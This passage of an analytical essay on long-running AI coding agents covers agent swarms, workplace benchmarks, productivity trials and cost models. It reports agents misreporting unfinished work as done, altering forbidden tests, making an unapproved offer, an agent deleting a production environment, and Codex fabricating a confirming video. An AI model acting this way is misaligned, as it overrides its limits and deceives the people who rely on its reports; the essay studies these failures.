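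Three days later, the project had build instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports using them to build a working browser. Google's home page was legible but had unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. On Willison's own site, a closing quotation mark appeared in several wrong places. In the later interview, Lin showed Wikipedia and CNN loading slowly but usably. JavaScript, which many interactive sites need, did not work, because an agent had switched it off while others were still building the engine.

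Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). That fairly describes the version Willison ran, but not the one embedding-shapes tried to build. It is also unclear whether the project needed so many agents. When Imustaskforhelp doubted that thousands of agents did better than one person with one agent, Willison replied that no compelling example of a swarm had appeared yet.

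### Did both projects fail silently?

Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, argues that people who report success with long unattended runs have usually not looked closely enough. In Gorman's account, an agent fails at a task without noticing and continues, and the errors spread into everything that depends on that task. Gorman cites these two projects as examples, saying they produced "a web browser and a C compiler that didn't work". Gorman also says mutation testing, which inserts deliberate faults to see whether the tests catch them, usually exposes such failures, but cites no mutation test of either program.

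The argument fits part of the compiler's record. The compiler printed no warning when it mistranslated a program, and its 99% pass rate gave little indication of how often this would happen. But Carlini was open about the limitations. The project's description, *Claude's C Compiler*, warns, "I do not recommend you use this code!" and adds that nobody had validated any of it. The compiler is unfit for real use, but "didn't work" is too strong, since it could build a copy of SQLite that gave correct answers.

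The browser is a poor example of silent failure because its compiler errors and failing checks were visible to anyone who looked. Cursor had chosen to tolerate temporary errors. The announcement was misleading because it showed the browser running but omitted that the published code did not compile.

Neither case shows errors building up until they couldn't be fixed. Eleven fixes removed every mistranslation that Regehr's tools could find. A later run of the browser project started from badly broken code and, according to Lin, had working code within a few days. The stronger evidence for Gorman's view comes from late in the compiler project, when fixes kept breaking other features.

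In an earlier post, *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026), Gorman argues more persuasively that going from 90% to 99% reliability is as hard as reaching 90%. A browser that mostly works may therefore still be far from one people could depend on.

### A proof that a computer could check

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across every problem they attempted would cost $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. At the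 same rates, the tokens for this proof would cost about $6.5 million.

OpenAI's agents had more guidance than Cursor's. The researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, reassigned agents from other problems when this one looked promising, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups.

GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results under fixed logical rules. Suppose an agent claims that whenever n² is divisible by 4, so is n. This is false for n = 2, since 2² is divisible by 4 but 2 is not. Lean would reject any attempted proof of the claim, so no finished proof could depend on it. The claim would pass a test suite that tried only 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, and other agents would then use it.

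In the earlier repair arithmetic, a checker like this catches every invalid step. Someone still has to find a valid replacement, so the checker can't ensure that a project succeeds, but it prevents an invalid proof from passing as finished. By contrast, nothing stopped GPT-5 from building an entire website on the wrong assumption that it was in the right directory.

According to OpenAI, the agents found the proof first and it was formally checked in Lean afterwards, so Lean did not necessarily keep errors from spreading during the search. Some of the 10,000 agents may have spent hours on mistaken ideas, but none of those mistakes could remain in the checked proof. Scientific American says Lean's certification all but guarantees that the result is correct.

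The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. People can check the statement far more easily than the whole proof because it is much shorter. Regehr raises a related concern in *Trust, But Verify*, arguing that even code proved correct benefits from an independent test that it does its job in the real world.

### Why tests catch only some errors

Each test covers one case, and even simple programs have too many to test them all. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take about 585 years. A compiler has to handle any program anyone might write, and people struggle with this too. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), and every one, including established ones, sometimes generated wrong code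 without warning.

A test suite can also become less informative as agents work to pass it. Carlini's agents worked through the failing tests until almost none remained, so the final pass rate was a better measure of how the compiler handled those tests than of how it handled other programs. Regehr's random programs exposed so many more errors partly because the agents had never worked on them.

A stricter partial check can help. Lin notes that Rust's compiler catches many mistakes before a program runs, such as a call to a function that no longer exists. But it can't check whether a button is in the right place on a web page. A complete check of a browser would need a precise statement of everything a browser should do, and web standards are spread across many long documents that leave some details open.

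### Two builds from the second half of 2026

In July, Cursor tested its improved swarm by having it rebuild the database SQLite in Rust, a task the old swarm had struggled with. The agents had 835 pages of documentation, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), but no source code or internet access. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that every version of the new system passed all the tests, while the old swarm was hindered by conflicts between its agents' changes. In January, Lin had said that most changes to the browser caused no such conflicts. A browser may be easier to divide into separate parts than a database.

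The improvement in coordination therefore seems real, but the tests still check only part of what matters. *Cursor Agent Swarms* identifies them as sqllogictest, a suite that checks the answers to database queries. A perfect score doesn't show that the new database is fast or that it would keep its data after a power cut. Cursor has become more open about such gaps. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin writes that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

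In an October project, a developer used Claude Opus 5.5 to build free replacements for seven Adobe applications, and some of that work also looked finished when it wasn't. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the developer predicted the replacements would roughly match Adobe's applications within a month, then conceded that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) found that the image editor could do some real work and that the drawing program was good enough for ordinary jobs. But it also found uneven performance, incomplete professional features, and some functions that seemed finished until the reviewers went beyond a simple demonstration.

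According to the project's own roadmap, it is 45% ready for real work and will need an estimated 2,300 to 4,100 more agent-hours to reach full parity. Sixteen agents working round the clock would finish that work in six to eleven days. But the estimate could easily be too low, because many of the remaining faults appear only in serious use and are therefore hard to count.

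## Agents as new employees: SWE-CoWork and ORGWorld

Anthropic and Cursor told their agents what to build, but agents in SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026, have to find out by asking colleagues, as new employees often do. The two best models passed about 63% of its hidden tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. In ORGWorld, a December benchmark of simulated office workdays, the best model solved almost 70% of them. Neither benchmark has human scores. In a third benchmark that does, the best agent beat professionals who were new to the company, although the conditions favoured the agent. There is therefore little evidence that agents do worse than an inexperienced employee at a single day's work. The claim is more plausible over several months, because an employee learns from the job.

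### A short note and 26 colleagues

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places a coding agent in a simulated engineering company with 26 colleagues, who each have their own responsibilities and know only part of what matters. In most coding benchmarks, the agent instead starts from a written description of the problem. The 101 assignments cover 11 programming languages, and each uses a different real software project. An assignment counts as complete only if the agent's code passes every hidden test for that assignment.

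In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the opening note averages just over 200 words. The rest of the information is spread across a project board, documents in several versions, old chats and earlier code changes, and on average six colleagues hold requirements that the agent needs. The agent has eight hours to question them, settle contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handoff note describing its work. The reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files on average, so most of these jobs would take a person far longer than three hours.

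GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven. None of the other nine models completed more than one. Seed Evolving, the next best, completed one and passed 39% of the new tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, so it obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

### One assignment, from note to failure

The following assignment is invented, but the researchers recorded every kind of mistake in it. Suppose a company sells group tickets, and the note asks the agent to let customers cancel some of the tickets in a group. The project board has a card for each part of the job, with the name of the colleague responsible.

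The agent asks the finance manager about refunds and learns that customers who cancel at least 48 hours ahead get their money back. An old document gives the limit as 24 hours, but the agent correctly follows the manager. It then asks the compliance officer what the program must record about each cancellation. The officer is busy and asks it to wait, and the agent starts on the code and never asks again.

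Over the next few hours, the agent edits dozens of files. It writes the refund rule for customers who paid by card but leaves out those who paid with a voucher, although the finance manager mentioned both. It guesses what the cancellation record should contain. Its own tests pass because they cover only card payments and the guessed record. In the handoff note, it reports refunds and records as finished.

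Suppose there are 30 hidden tests. Five fail because the record lacks information that the compliance officer would have asked for, and six fail because of the vouchers. The agent passes 19 of the 30 tests, or 63%, and the assignment counts as a failure. If the agent had received every requirement in writing at the start, it might also have passed the five record tests and scored 80%, but the assignment would still have counted as a failure because of the voucher fault.

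### Where Opus 5.5 lost the requirements

The researchers traced individual requirements through the runs of Claude Opus 5.5. When the agent asked about a card, its first question went to the responsible colleague 93% of the time on average. That figure excludes cards it never asked about, so it doesn't show whether the agent asked all the questions it should have. The agent obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held.

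One reason is that the agent did not return to colleagues who had put it off. According to Cornelißen, this happened in 153 of 450 cases, or about a third. The lapse may occur because new results push the request further back in the agent's log, and the agent has no natural reminder that someone still owes it an answer, though the researchers did not test this. A person might also forget, but the colleague might then bring up the request.

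The agent also failed to meet requirements it had already learned about. Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% failed because of how the agent implemented a requirement it knew about. In 49 runs, the agent stopped with parts of the assignment unfinished.

Much of this was not apparent from the handoff notes. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A manager who read a note listing ten finished items should therefore expect about three to be faulty, without knowing which. The false reports may not have been deliberate. In the invented assignment, the agent's own tests gave it some reason to think the refunds worked. But in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly forbade changes to existing tests, agents altered or deleted test code anyway.

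The numbers are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.6 Terra played all the colleagues, and a real compliance officer might be more or less helpful than a simulated one. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agent's behaviour. The detailed analysis covers only Opus 5.5, and other models may lose requirements in different places.

### Complete instructions, but no more complete assignments

To find out how much the missing information mattered, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start. Both models' test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither model completed more assignments.

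Giving GPT-6 Astra complete requirements cut its share of failed tests from 37% to about 21%, a reduction of roughly 43%. Similarly, 44% of Opus 5.5's traceable failures had some cause other than faulty implementation of a known requirement. Better questions would help both models, but more than half of the failed tests would remain.

It is still surprising that the number of completed assignments did not rise at all. Suppose an assignment had k independent parts, each with a 63% chance of being right. The chance of getting them all right would be 0.63ᵏ, which equals GPT-6 Astra's 7.9% when k is about 5.5. If the chance for each part then rose to 79%, the agent should complete 0.79^5.5, or about 27%, of the assignments, which is around 28 instead of eight.

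The parts are evidently not independent. The extra passes must have come mostly in assignments that also failed for another reason. Perhaps most assignments contain at least one piece of programming that the agent gets wrong even with full instructions. Some hidden tests may also check behaviour that even the full requirements leave out, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Having a few experienced programmers attempt a sample of the assignments with the same full requirements would help to separate these explanations.

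The difficulty of the programming probably accounts for much of it. In Lolbench, whose jobs are also very large, agents worked from detailed proposals and didn't have to question colleagues, yet the best agent completed only 14%. An agent has many chances to leave something unfinished in a job that large, whether its instructions come from a document or from colleagues.

### Nine-hour days at the office

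*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests organisational work more broadly. It simulates 56 companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. Over a nine-hour workday, the agent has to handle routine duties while coordinating a project across several departments. Only colleagues can complete the project's subtasks, so the agent has to request these subtasks in the right order and keep track of the answers as new events interrupt it. A program checks the outcome, and the agent fails the day if it misses a single duty or takes a single forbidden action.

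Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

Both benchmarks require complete success, so the scoring rule can't explain why the top score is 70% in ORGWorld and 8% in SWE-CoWork. Part of the gap may come from the models tested. Fable 5.2 is newer than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the wide spread of scores in ORGWorld suggests that the choice of model matters a lot for this kind of work. But Fable 5.2 is only slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, so it probably wouldn't complete most of the assignments in SWE-CoWork.

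*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of the work. This third benchmark puts agents into 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing. The individual actions, such as updating a schedule or sending an email, are easy, but it is hard to know whose approval is needed, what a customer may be told and when to wait. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, passed 68.2% of the workdays on a single run, similar to Fable 5.2's result in ORGWorld. Cognition's commercial agent Devin, using Opus 5.5, passed 35.0%.

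Opus 5.5 completed 7% of the large programming assignments and 35% of these office days, and a newer model passed almost twice as many of the office days. On these figures, the kind of work and the newer model each account for roughly half of the gap between the lowest and highest results. This split is very rough, because Devin's scaffold may have held Opus 5.5 back and the researchers kept only office tasks that at least one of four models, including Opus 5.5, had failed.

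An agent that scores 70% still needs a lot of supervision. If each workday were an independent draw from ORGWorld, Fable 5.2 would finish a five-day week without a failure about one week in six. An office might tolerate some of those failures, since the benchmark treats a late routine report the same as a forbidden payment.

### What would a person score?

Wong's team had experts review the ORGWorld tasks and checked that they were solvable, but these checks don't show how often a person would succeed. Barres and colleagues compared their CoworkerBench with nine similar benchmarks, including SWE-CoWork and an earlier version of ORGWorld, and found that only CoworkerBench reported scores for people put in the agent's position.

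A human newcomer given the same eight hours on SWE-CoWork would probably complete almost nothing. To match the length of the average reference solution, they would have to write more than six new lines a minute, with no breaks and no time to question six colleagues. Many professionals could presumably complete such a job in a few weeks, so whether the agent or the newcomer looks better depends on the deadline.

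Fifty-four professionals took the agent's place in CoworkerBench, which tests office work. Those who worked alone met 39.6% of the individual requirements and fully passed only 6.2% of their workdays. With an AI assistant, the share of requirements met rose by 20 percentage points.

These results understate what people can do. The participants were new to the company, and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, so a simulated eight-hour day would last one real hour. Each of the agent's turns took 30 simulated seconds, however much it had to read, while the participants had less than four real seconds to do anything in that time.

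Many participants also thought they would do better in a familiar job. They explained 286 of their missed checks and said they would or probably would have met 204 of those in their own work. If the same proportion held for all missed checks, participants working alone would have met about 83% of the checks instead of 40%. These self-assessments may be too generous, but the low scores are not surprising, since participants were rushed and on their first day at an unfamiliar company.

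On 27 of the tasks, the researchers could compare people and agents check by check:

| What the checks cover | People | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task correctly and on time | 58% | 85% | 94% |
| Keeping people informed | 62% | 85% | 93% |
| Honesty | 72% | 81% | 92% |
| Respecting other people's authority | 49% | 68% | 90% |
| Judgment under risk | 56% | 62% | 95% |
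| Discretion and fairness | 55% | 57% | 79% |

Participants had an AI assistant in about two-thirds of these human workdays, so the first column doesn't describe people working alone. The average agent's lead was statistically significant only for doing the task, keeping people informed and respecting authority. The average agent and the participants were about equal on discretion, which includes keeping secrets and not embarrassing colleagues in public. A fast clock probably hurts people more when they have a lot to do than when the right choice is to keep quiet.

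The participants were professionals, not trainees, so the complaint about inexperienced employees remains mostly untested. Barres and colleagues cite an October post in which one of their team, Aden Barton, reports as his main finding that AI now outperforms junior accountants. Barton's employer, Mercor, recruits human experts to help train and test AI models, so it has a commercial interest in such comparisons.

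### How people fail long tasks

The main evidence on how well people do technical work comes from METR's timed attempts, in which professionals sometimes gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time. So if an agent fails half of its three-hour tasks, a person would not necessarily have completed all of them.

People's success does seem to decline more slowly than agents' does as tasks get longer. In Hamilton's Weibull curves, the probability of success at a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/h)ᵏ, where h is the 50% horizon and k is the shape parameter, about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. If a person and an agent both completed half of the three-hour tasks, the curves imply that the person would complete 22% of the 24-hour tasks and the agent between 1% and 9%.

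That comparison assumes equal horizons, but the best agents of late 2026 have probably passed that point. The human figure also mixes people of different ability, and someone skilled enough to finish a three-hour task may well finish a long one too. Whether people give up also depends partly on patience and pay. A contractor may decide a difficult bug is not worth another afternoon, whereas an employee who is stuck can usually ask for help or return to it the next day.

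### Asking, waiting and admitting mistakes

Agents are clearly faster than people, and they bring broad technical knowledge to an unfamiliar company. In CoworkerBench, the average agent passed 95% of the checks that required only technical skill, while the human participants passed 69%.

Yet agents often fail to use the time they have. Across all the models in CoworkerBench, one of the most common failures was waiting past a deadline, for example because the agent had set one long pause and resumed too late. This accounted for 573 of about 6,200 failed checks. Another 450 checks failed because the agent signed off hours before the end of its shift and missed later messages.

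In 154 cases, the agent asked the right person a question but acted within minutes, before that person could answer. In 274 cases, it didn't ask the person who knew. These failures resemble the unanswered questions in SWE-CoWork, where the agent usually knew whom to ask but didn't complete the exchange.

One workday shows that a single mistake may be enough to turn a good day into a bad one. The agent was the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast had displaced a local show. It updated the listings, sent the revised schedule to the department that places advertisements, and informed the control room and the newsroom. It also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had answered, although the advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, required the manager's written agreement first. The advertiser replied as though the slot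 was available. The agent later wrote that there was no confirmed date, but it could not undo the offer.

In three runs of this workday, GPT-6.2 Astra made the unapproved offer twice and passed every check once. On the 94 tasks with three valid runs, it succeeded at least once on 84% but all three times on only 50%. An employer who saw one successful run could wrongly conclude that the agent was ready to work alone.

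More reasoning only partly fixes these failures. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort, the models omitted required actions 30% less often and took forbidden ones 10% less often. The agent that made the offer was already at its highest reasoning setting.

The agent would also probably not have reported the mistake. The researchers asked five models to read 446 workdays without the list of checks and say whether the agent had handled each one well. Four of the five objected to only 22–38% of the failed days. The five models read the two days with the unapproved offer 30 times in all and approved every time. In 19 of those readings, the model described the offer in its explanation and called it right. A second agent is therefore a poor substitute for a manager if both agents have the same mistaken view of what the job allows. The human participants passed 72% of the honesty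 checks and the average agent passed 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are not good evidence that newcomers report their own failures more reliably, but a newcomer's manager can ask about a particular doubt and expect a better answer next time.

### Learning on the job

None of these tests lets an agent become experienced, because the agent starts each workday new to the company. Even on the television station's second and third workdays, the agent had no memory of the first, whereas a person repeating the same day would probably remember people such as the sales manager.

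In a small comparison by METR, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers. Some of that gap may come from differences in skill, but most of it presumably comes from the maintainers' familiarity with the project.

Suppose a repair takes a maintainer one hour and a new employee ten, and the employee's time halves with each month on the project until it matches the maintainer's. An agent that learns nothing takes three hours every time. On the first day, the agent is more than three times as fast as the employee. The employee overtakes it before the end of the second month and is three times as fast by the end of the fourth. The rate of learning is invented, but with any steady improvement like this, an agent that beats the employee in a one-day test may lose in a one-year test.

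The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this the main objection to forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025). Patel had spent more than 100 hours building language-model tools for podcast production, such as rewriting transcripts, and found that the models were respectable at first but couldn't improve with practice as a person would. Patel argued that people are useful largely because they build up context and learn from their own failures. Patel compared working with the models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first wrong note and writing instructions for the next beginner, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the instructions became.

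Patel accepted that a model can learn a user's preferences during a session, but doubted that a written summary could preserve them afterwards. The evidence since then is mixed. Notes were enough for the agents that built Anthropic's compiler to continue from one session to the next. But Cheng and colleagues found that failed attempts left in a model's context can lower its accuracy, so a record of past mistakes can harm an agent even if a person might learn from it.

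In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

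That progress is only indirect evidence about learning on the job, because a mathematical proof can be checked without knowing anything about the people who want it or asking colleagues to clarify the theorem. But stronger models could make the 2025 objection matter less. If an agent could understand a codebase thoroughly within minutes, it would gain much less from months of familiarity. It would still have to learn what nobody has written down, such as which of two contradictory documents the finance manager follows. A benchmark could test this by keeping the same agent in the same simulated company for several weeks, with its notes intact, and measuring whether it makes fewer mistakes in the last week than in the first.

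## What the failures cost when work is handed to agents

An agent that often fails can still save money if someone can check its work cheaply. In a simple cost model, letting an agent try a three-hour task first pays off if it succeeds more than about 28% of the time, and the best agents of late 2026 succeed well above that rate. But one missed fault can cost more than many successes save. The evidence from real work has shifted in the agents' favour since early 2025, when AI tools slowed experienced developers down in a METR trial. By November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of help from AI.

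### A cost model for a three-hour task

Suppose a company lets an agent try each three-hour task once. Someone reviews the result, and if it isn't good enough, a person does the task from scratch. If p is the agent's chance of success, then

expected cost = run + review + (1 − p) × wage × human time

These prices are illustrative. The run costs $10, slightly more than the 100-step run priced earlier. The review costs $40, and the person earns $60 an hour, or $180 for the task.

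| Chance of success | Expected cost | Compared with using a person |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $185 | $5 more |
| 44% | $151 | $29 less |
| 70% | $104 | $76 less |
| 90% | $68 | $112 less |

On METR's curve, GPT-5 had a 44% chance of completing a three-hour task, and the best agents of November 2026 are probably near 90%. If a success saves $180 and the run and review cost $50, trying the agent first saves money on average when its chance of success is above 28%.

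However, p should count only work that is good enough to use. If maintainers rejected half of the changes that pass the tests, as in METR's study, GPT-5's p would fall to 22% and the expected cost would rise to $190.

The saving also depends on who would otherwise do the work. A maintainer who can do an outsider's three-hour task in 10 to 36 minutes costs $10 to $36 at the same wage. Using the agent would then lose money even if it never failed, unless the maintainer could also review its work much faster.

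The cost model understates the value of using agents in two ways. It counts a failed attempt as worthless, although a person can sometimes repair it. It also includes the cost of reviewing the agent's work but not the person's. If both need a $40 review, the agent only has to succeed 23% of the time to break even.

As agents improve, review becomes the largest cost. At a 90% success rate, it makes up $40 of the $68, so halving review time would save more than making tokens free.

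### Retries and missed faults

Retrying can cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of its tasks, always fails on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, roughly as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. With one attempt at each task, the expected cost is $140 per task. If the company retries every failure, only one retry in six succeeds, because two-thirds of the failures are on tasks the agent can't do. Each retry costs $50 and saves an average of $30 in labour.

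If the agent had a 50% chance of succeeding at every task, a retry would save $90. A reliable automatic test would also make retrying worthwhile, because people would review only the attempts that passed. The average retry would then cost about $17.

Missed faults are harder to price. Suppose the reviewer misses a share m of the agent's failures, and each missed failure later costs D. The formula becomes

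expected cost = run + review + (1 − p) × [(1 − m) × wage × human time + m × D]

If p is 70% and m is 20%, this comes to $93 + 0.06 × D. The agent becomes more expensive than the person when a missed failure costs more than about $1,450. People also leave unnoticed faults, and if they do so in 3% of tasks, the threshold rises to about $2,300. A misplaced button costs less than that, but an outage at a large online shop can cost far more. So an agent with the same success rate could be a good choice for an internal report but a bad one for a payment system.

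### Experienced developers on their own projects

From February to June 2025, METR tested how AI tools affect real work. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk about the trial, 16 experienced developers from large, mature open-source projects each worked on about 16 real issues, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The issues took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

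Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that the developers thought AI was speeding them up, even though it was slowing them down. Companies therefore can't rely on their developers' impressions to estimate how much time agents save.

The slowdown is roughly what the cost model would predict for people who know their code well, since they have little time to save and still have to check the agent's work. Inexperience with the tools may also have contributed. Domenic, a participant who works on Google's Chrome browser, could not use most of the leading AI coding tools at work and had practised with them only on weekend projects.

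METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished their tasks in 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time with AI (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the problem. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR did not allow AI.

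These gaps probably make AI look less useful than it was, because the missing tasks and developers are the ones most likely to benefit. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support to this. It estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

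The trial also timed one task at a time, but many developers now work on a second task while an agent handles the first. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. That is plausible given the selection problems, but the trial can't show by how much.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

METR (2026) also tried a method that didn't require anyone to give up AI, analysing 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR compared these estimates with the time the staff had spent, measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message.

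The staff appeared to save time by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The estimates include some of the time lost to failure, because they count the hours people spent on failed work but treat its output as zero. They leave out faults that emerged later, and if someone abandoned a session without complaining, the model tended to classify the work as successful.

METR treats these factors as soft upper limits on the real gain in productivity, because people choose agents for tasks where they expect agents to help, and also use them for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes, the equivalent of 3.5 would not have existed without AI. Having an agent write a tool that would have taken ten hours by hand doesn't save ten hours if nobody would have written it otherwise. Epoch AI treats its estimate for the engineers who build OpenAI's Codex as an upper limit for the same reason.

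Time spent on work other than coding reduces the gain further. In METR's example, a researcher works four times as fast during four hours of coding but spends another four hours in meetings, so the overall gain is a factor of 2.5.

METR checked the language model's time estimates against only 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually too high. The person with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Running several agents may save more time, but some of the extra work may be less valuable.

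### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can finish whole freelance projects that clients have paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 projects from 23 fields, including software, architecture and video animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of work and $140,000 in value. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

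The best score at the launch in October 2025 was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that scores by July 2026 were 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reported newer results from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%, against about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

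Under the cost model, the average project is worth about $580. An agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time would save about $92 per project before the costs of running it and checking its work. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, so a run that used the full budget would lose money even if review were free. At a 41.3% success rate, the saving rises to about $240, which would leave about $90 for review if the run still cost $150. Actual costs may be lower because many runs didn't reach the limit, but the savings may also be lower if agents succeed more often on cheaper projects.

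Evidence from July suggests that review can't be left to another AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the human results for earlier AI models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects it accepted fell below the human reviewers' standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. To detect this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which current agents do badly.

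An AI critic was still useful during the work. The agents tended to overrate their own output, so the researchers added a second agent that reviewed each draft and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results.

Unlike on METR's tasks, the agents' success rate on these projects did not fall as the human time increased. Some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, remained too hard for the agents, while some that take people a long time took the agents minutes. If an agent is equally likely to complete a five-hour project and a 50-hour one, giving it the longer one is more worthwhile, because a success saves ten times as much labour. This may not hold for coding, where the Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI.

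### Faults that reached users

At Amazon, missed faults led to more review work. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report on a March 2026 briefing note from the company's online shopping business. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed changes made with generative AI among the causes. Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for such changes.

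In the cost model, an agent with a 70% success rate saves $126 of labour per task, or $76 after subtracting the $10 run and the $40 review. A senior engineer who costs $120 an hour could spend 38 minutes on the approval before the remaining saving disappeared. A rule like Amazon's therefore doesn't have to make agents uneconomic, but it takes time from the people who are usually hardest to replace.

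In a separate incident in December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to calculate their costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Orosz holds the engineers responsible because they gave the agent permission to do this, but notes that developers are still learning what agents might do with such permissions. Reviewing the code afterwards would not have prevented the damage, because it came from the action itself.

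Orosz also describes a fault on Anthropic's own website. Anything a paying customer typed while the page was loading disappeared about a second later. Anthropic fixed this within three days of Orosz's public complaint. Claude wrote about 80% of the company's code at the time, but Orosz doesn't show that an agent caused this fault. Orosz thinks Anthropic's speed may still have been good business, since a fast-growing company can fix minor flaws later. An established cloud provider that sells reliability can less easily put off such fixes.

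These cases show that faults from agents can reach users, but not how often they do. Nobody has published both the number of changes made with agents at Amazon and the number of incidents, or the same figures for changes that people made alone.

### Fabricated evidence that still saved time

Some failures are alarming but do little harm. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find which change to a program had introduced a bug in its user interface. The agent first named a change made after the period Luu had specified, which could not have been the cause, and then one or two others that were clearly wrong. Its next answer was plausible, and it said it had confirmed this one with a test.

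Luu asked for a video of the fault in the real program. The agent wrongly said it didn't have permission to record one and instead produced a video from a separate test browser. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but the agent had built an artificial setup that made its answer look right. When Luu tried both versions by hand, the fault did not behave that way.

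The next change the agent named was the correct one. Luu considers the exercise a huge time saver and began to use agents much more heavily afterwards. It saved time partly because searching the project's history by hand would have been slow, while checking one suspected change was quick. The agent could therefore be wrong several times and still save labour. Trusting the video would have led Luu to miss the fault.

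Luu proposes more automatic testing to deal with unreliable agents. Luu worked at Centaur, a hardware company that did not normally review code and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran random tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Luu says this gave much better quality than any process that relied on review. Such a system could greatly reduce the $40 in the model, but only where a machine can detect a wrong result. It also costs money to staff, since Centaur employed about as many test engineers as designers.

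### Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast

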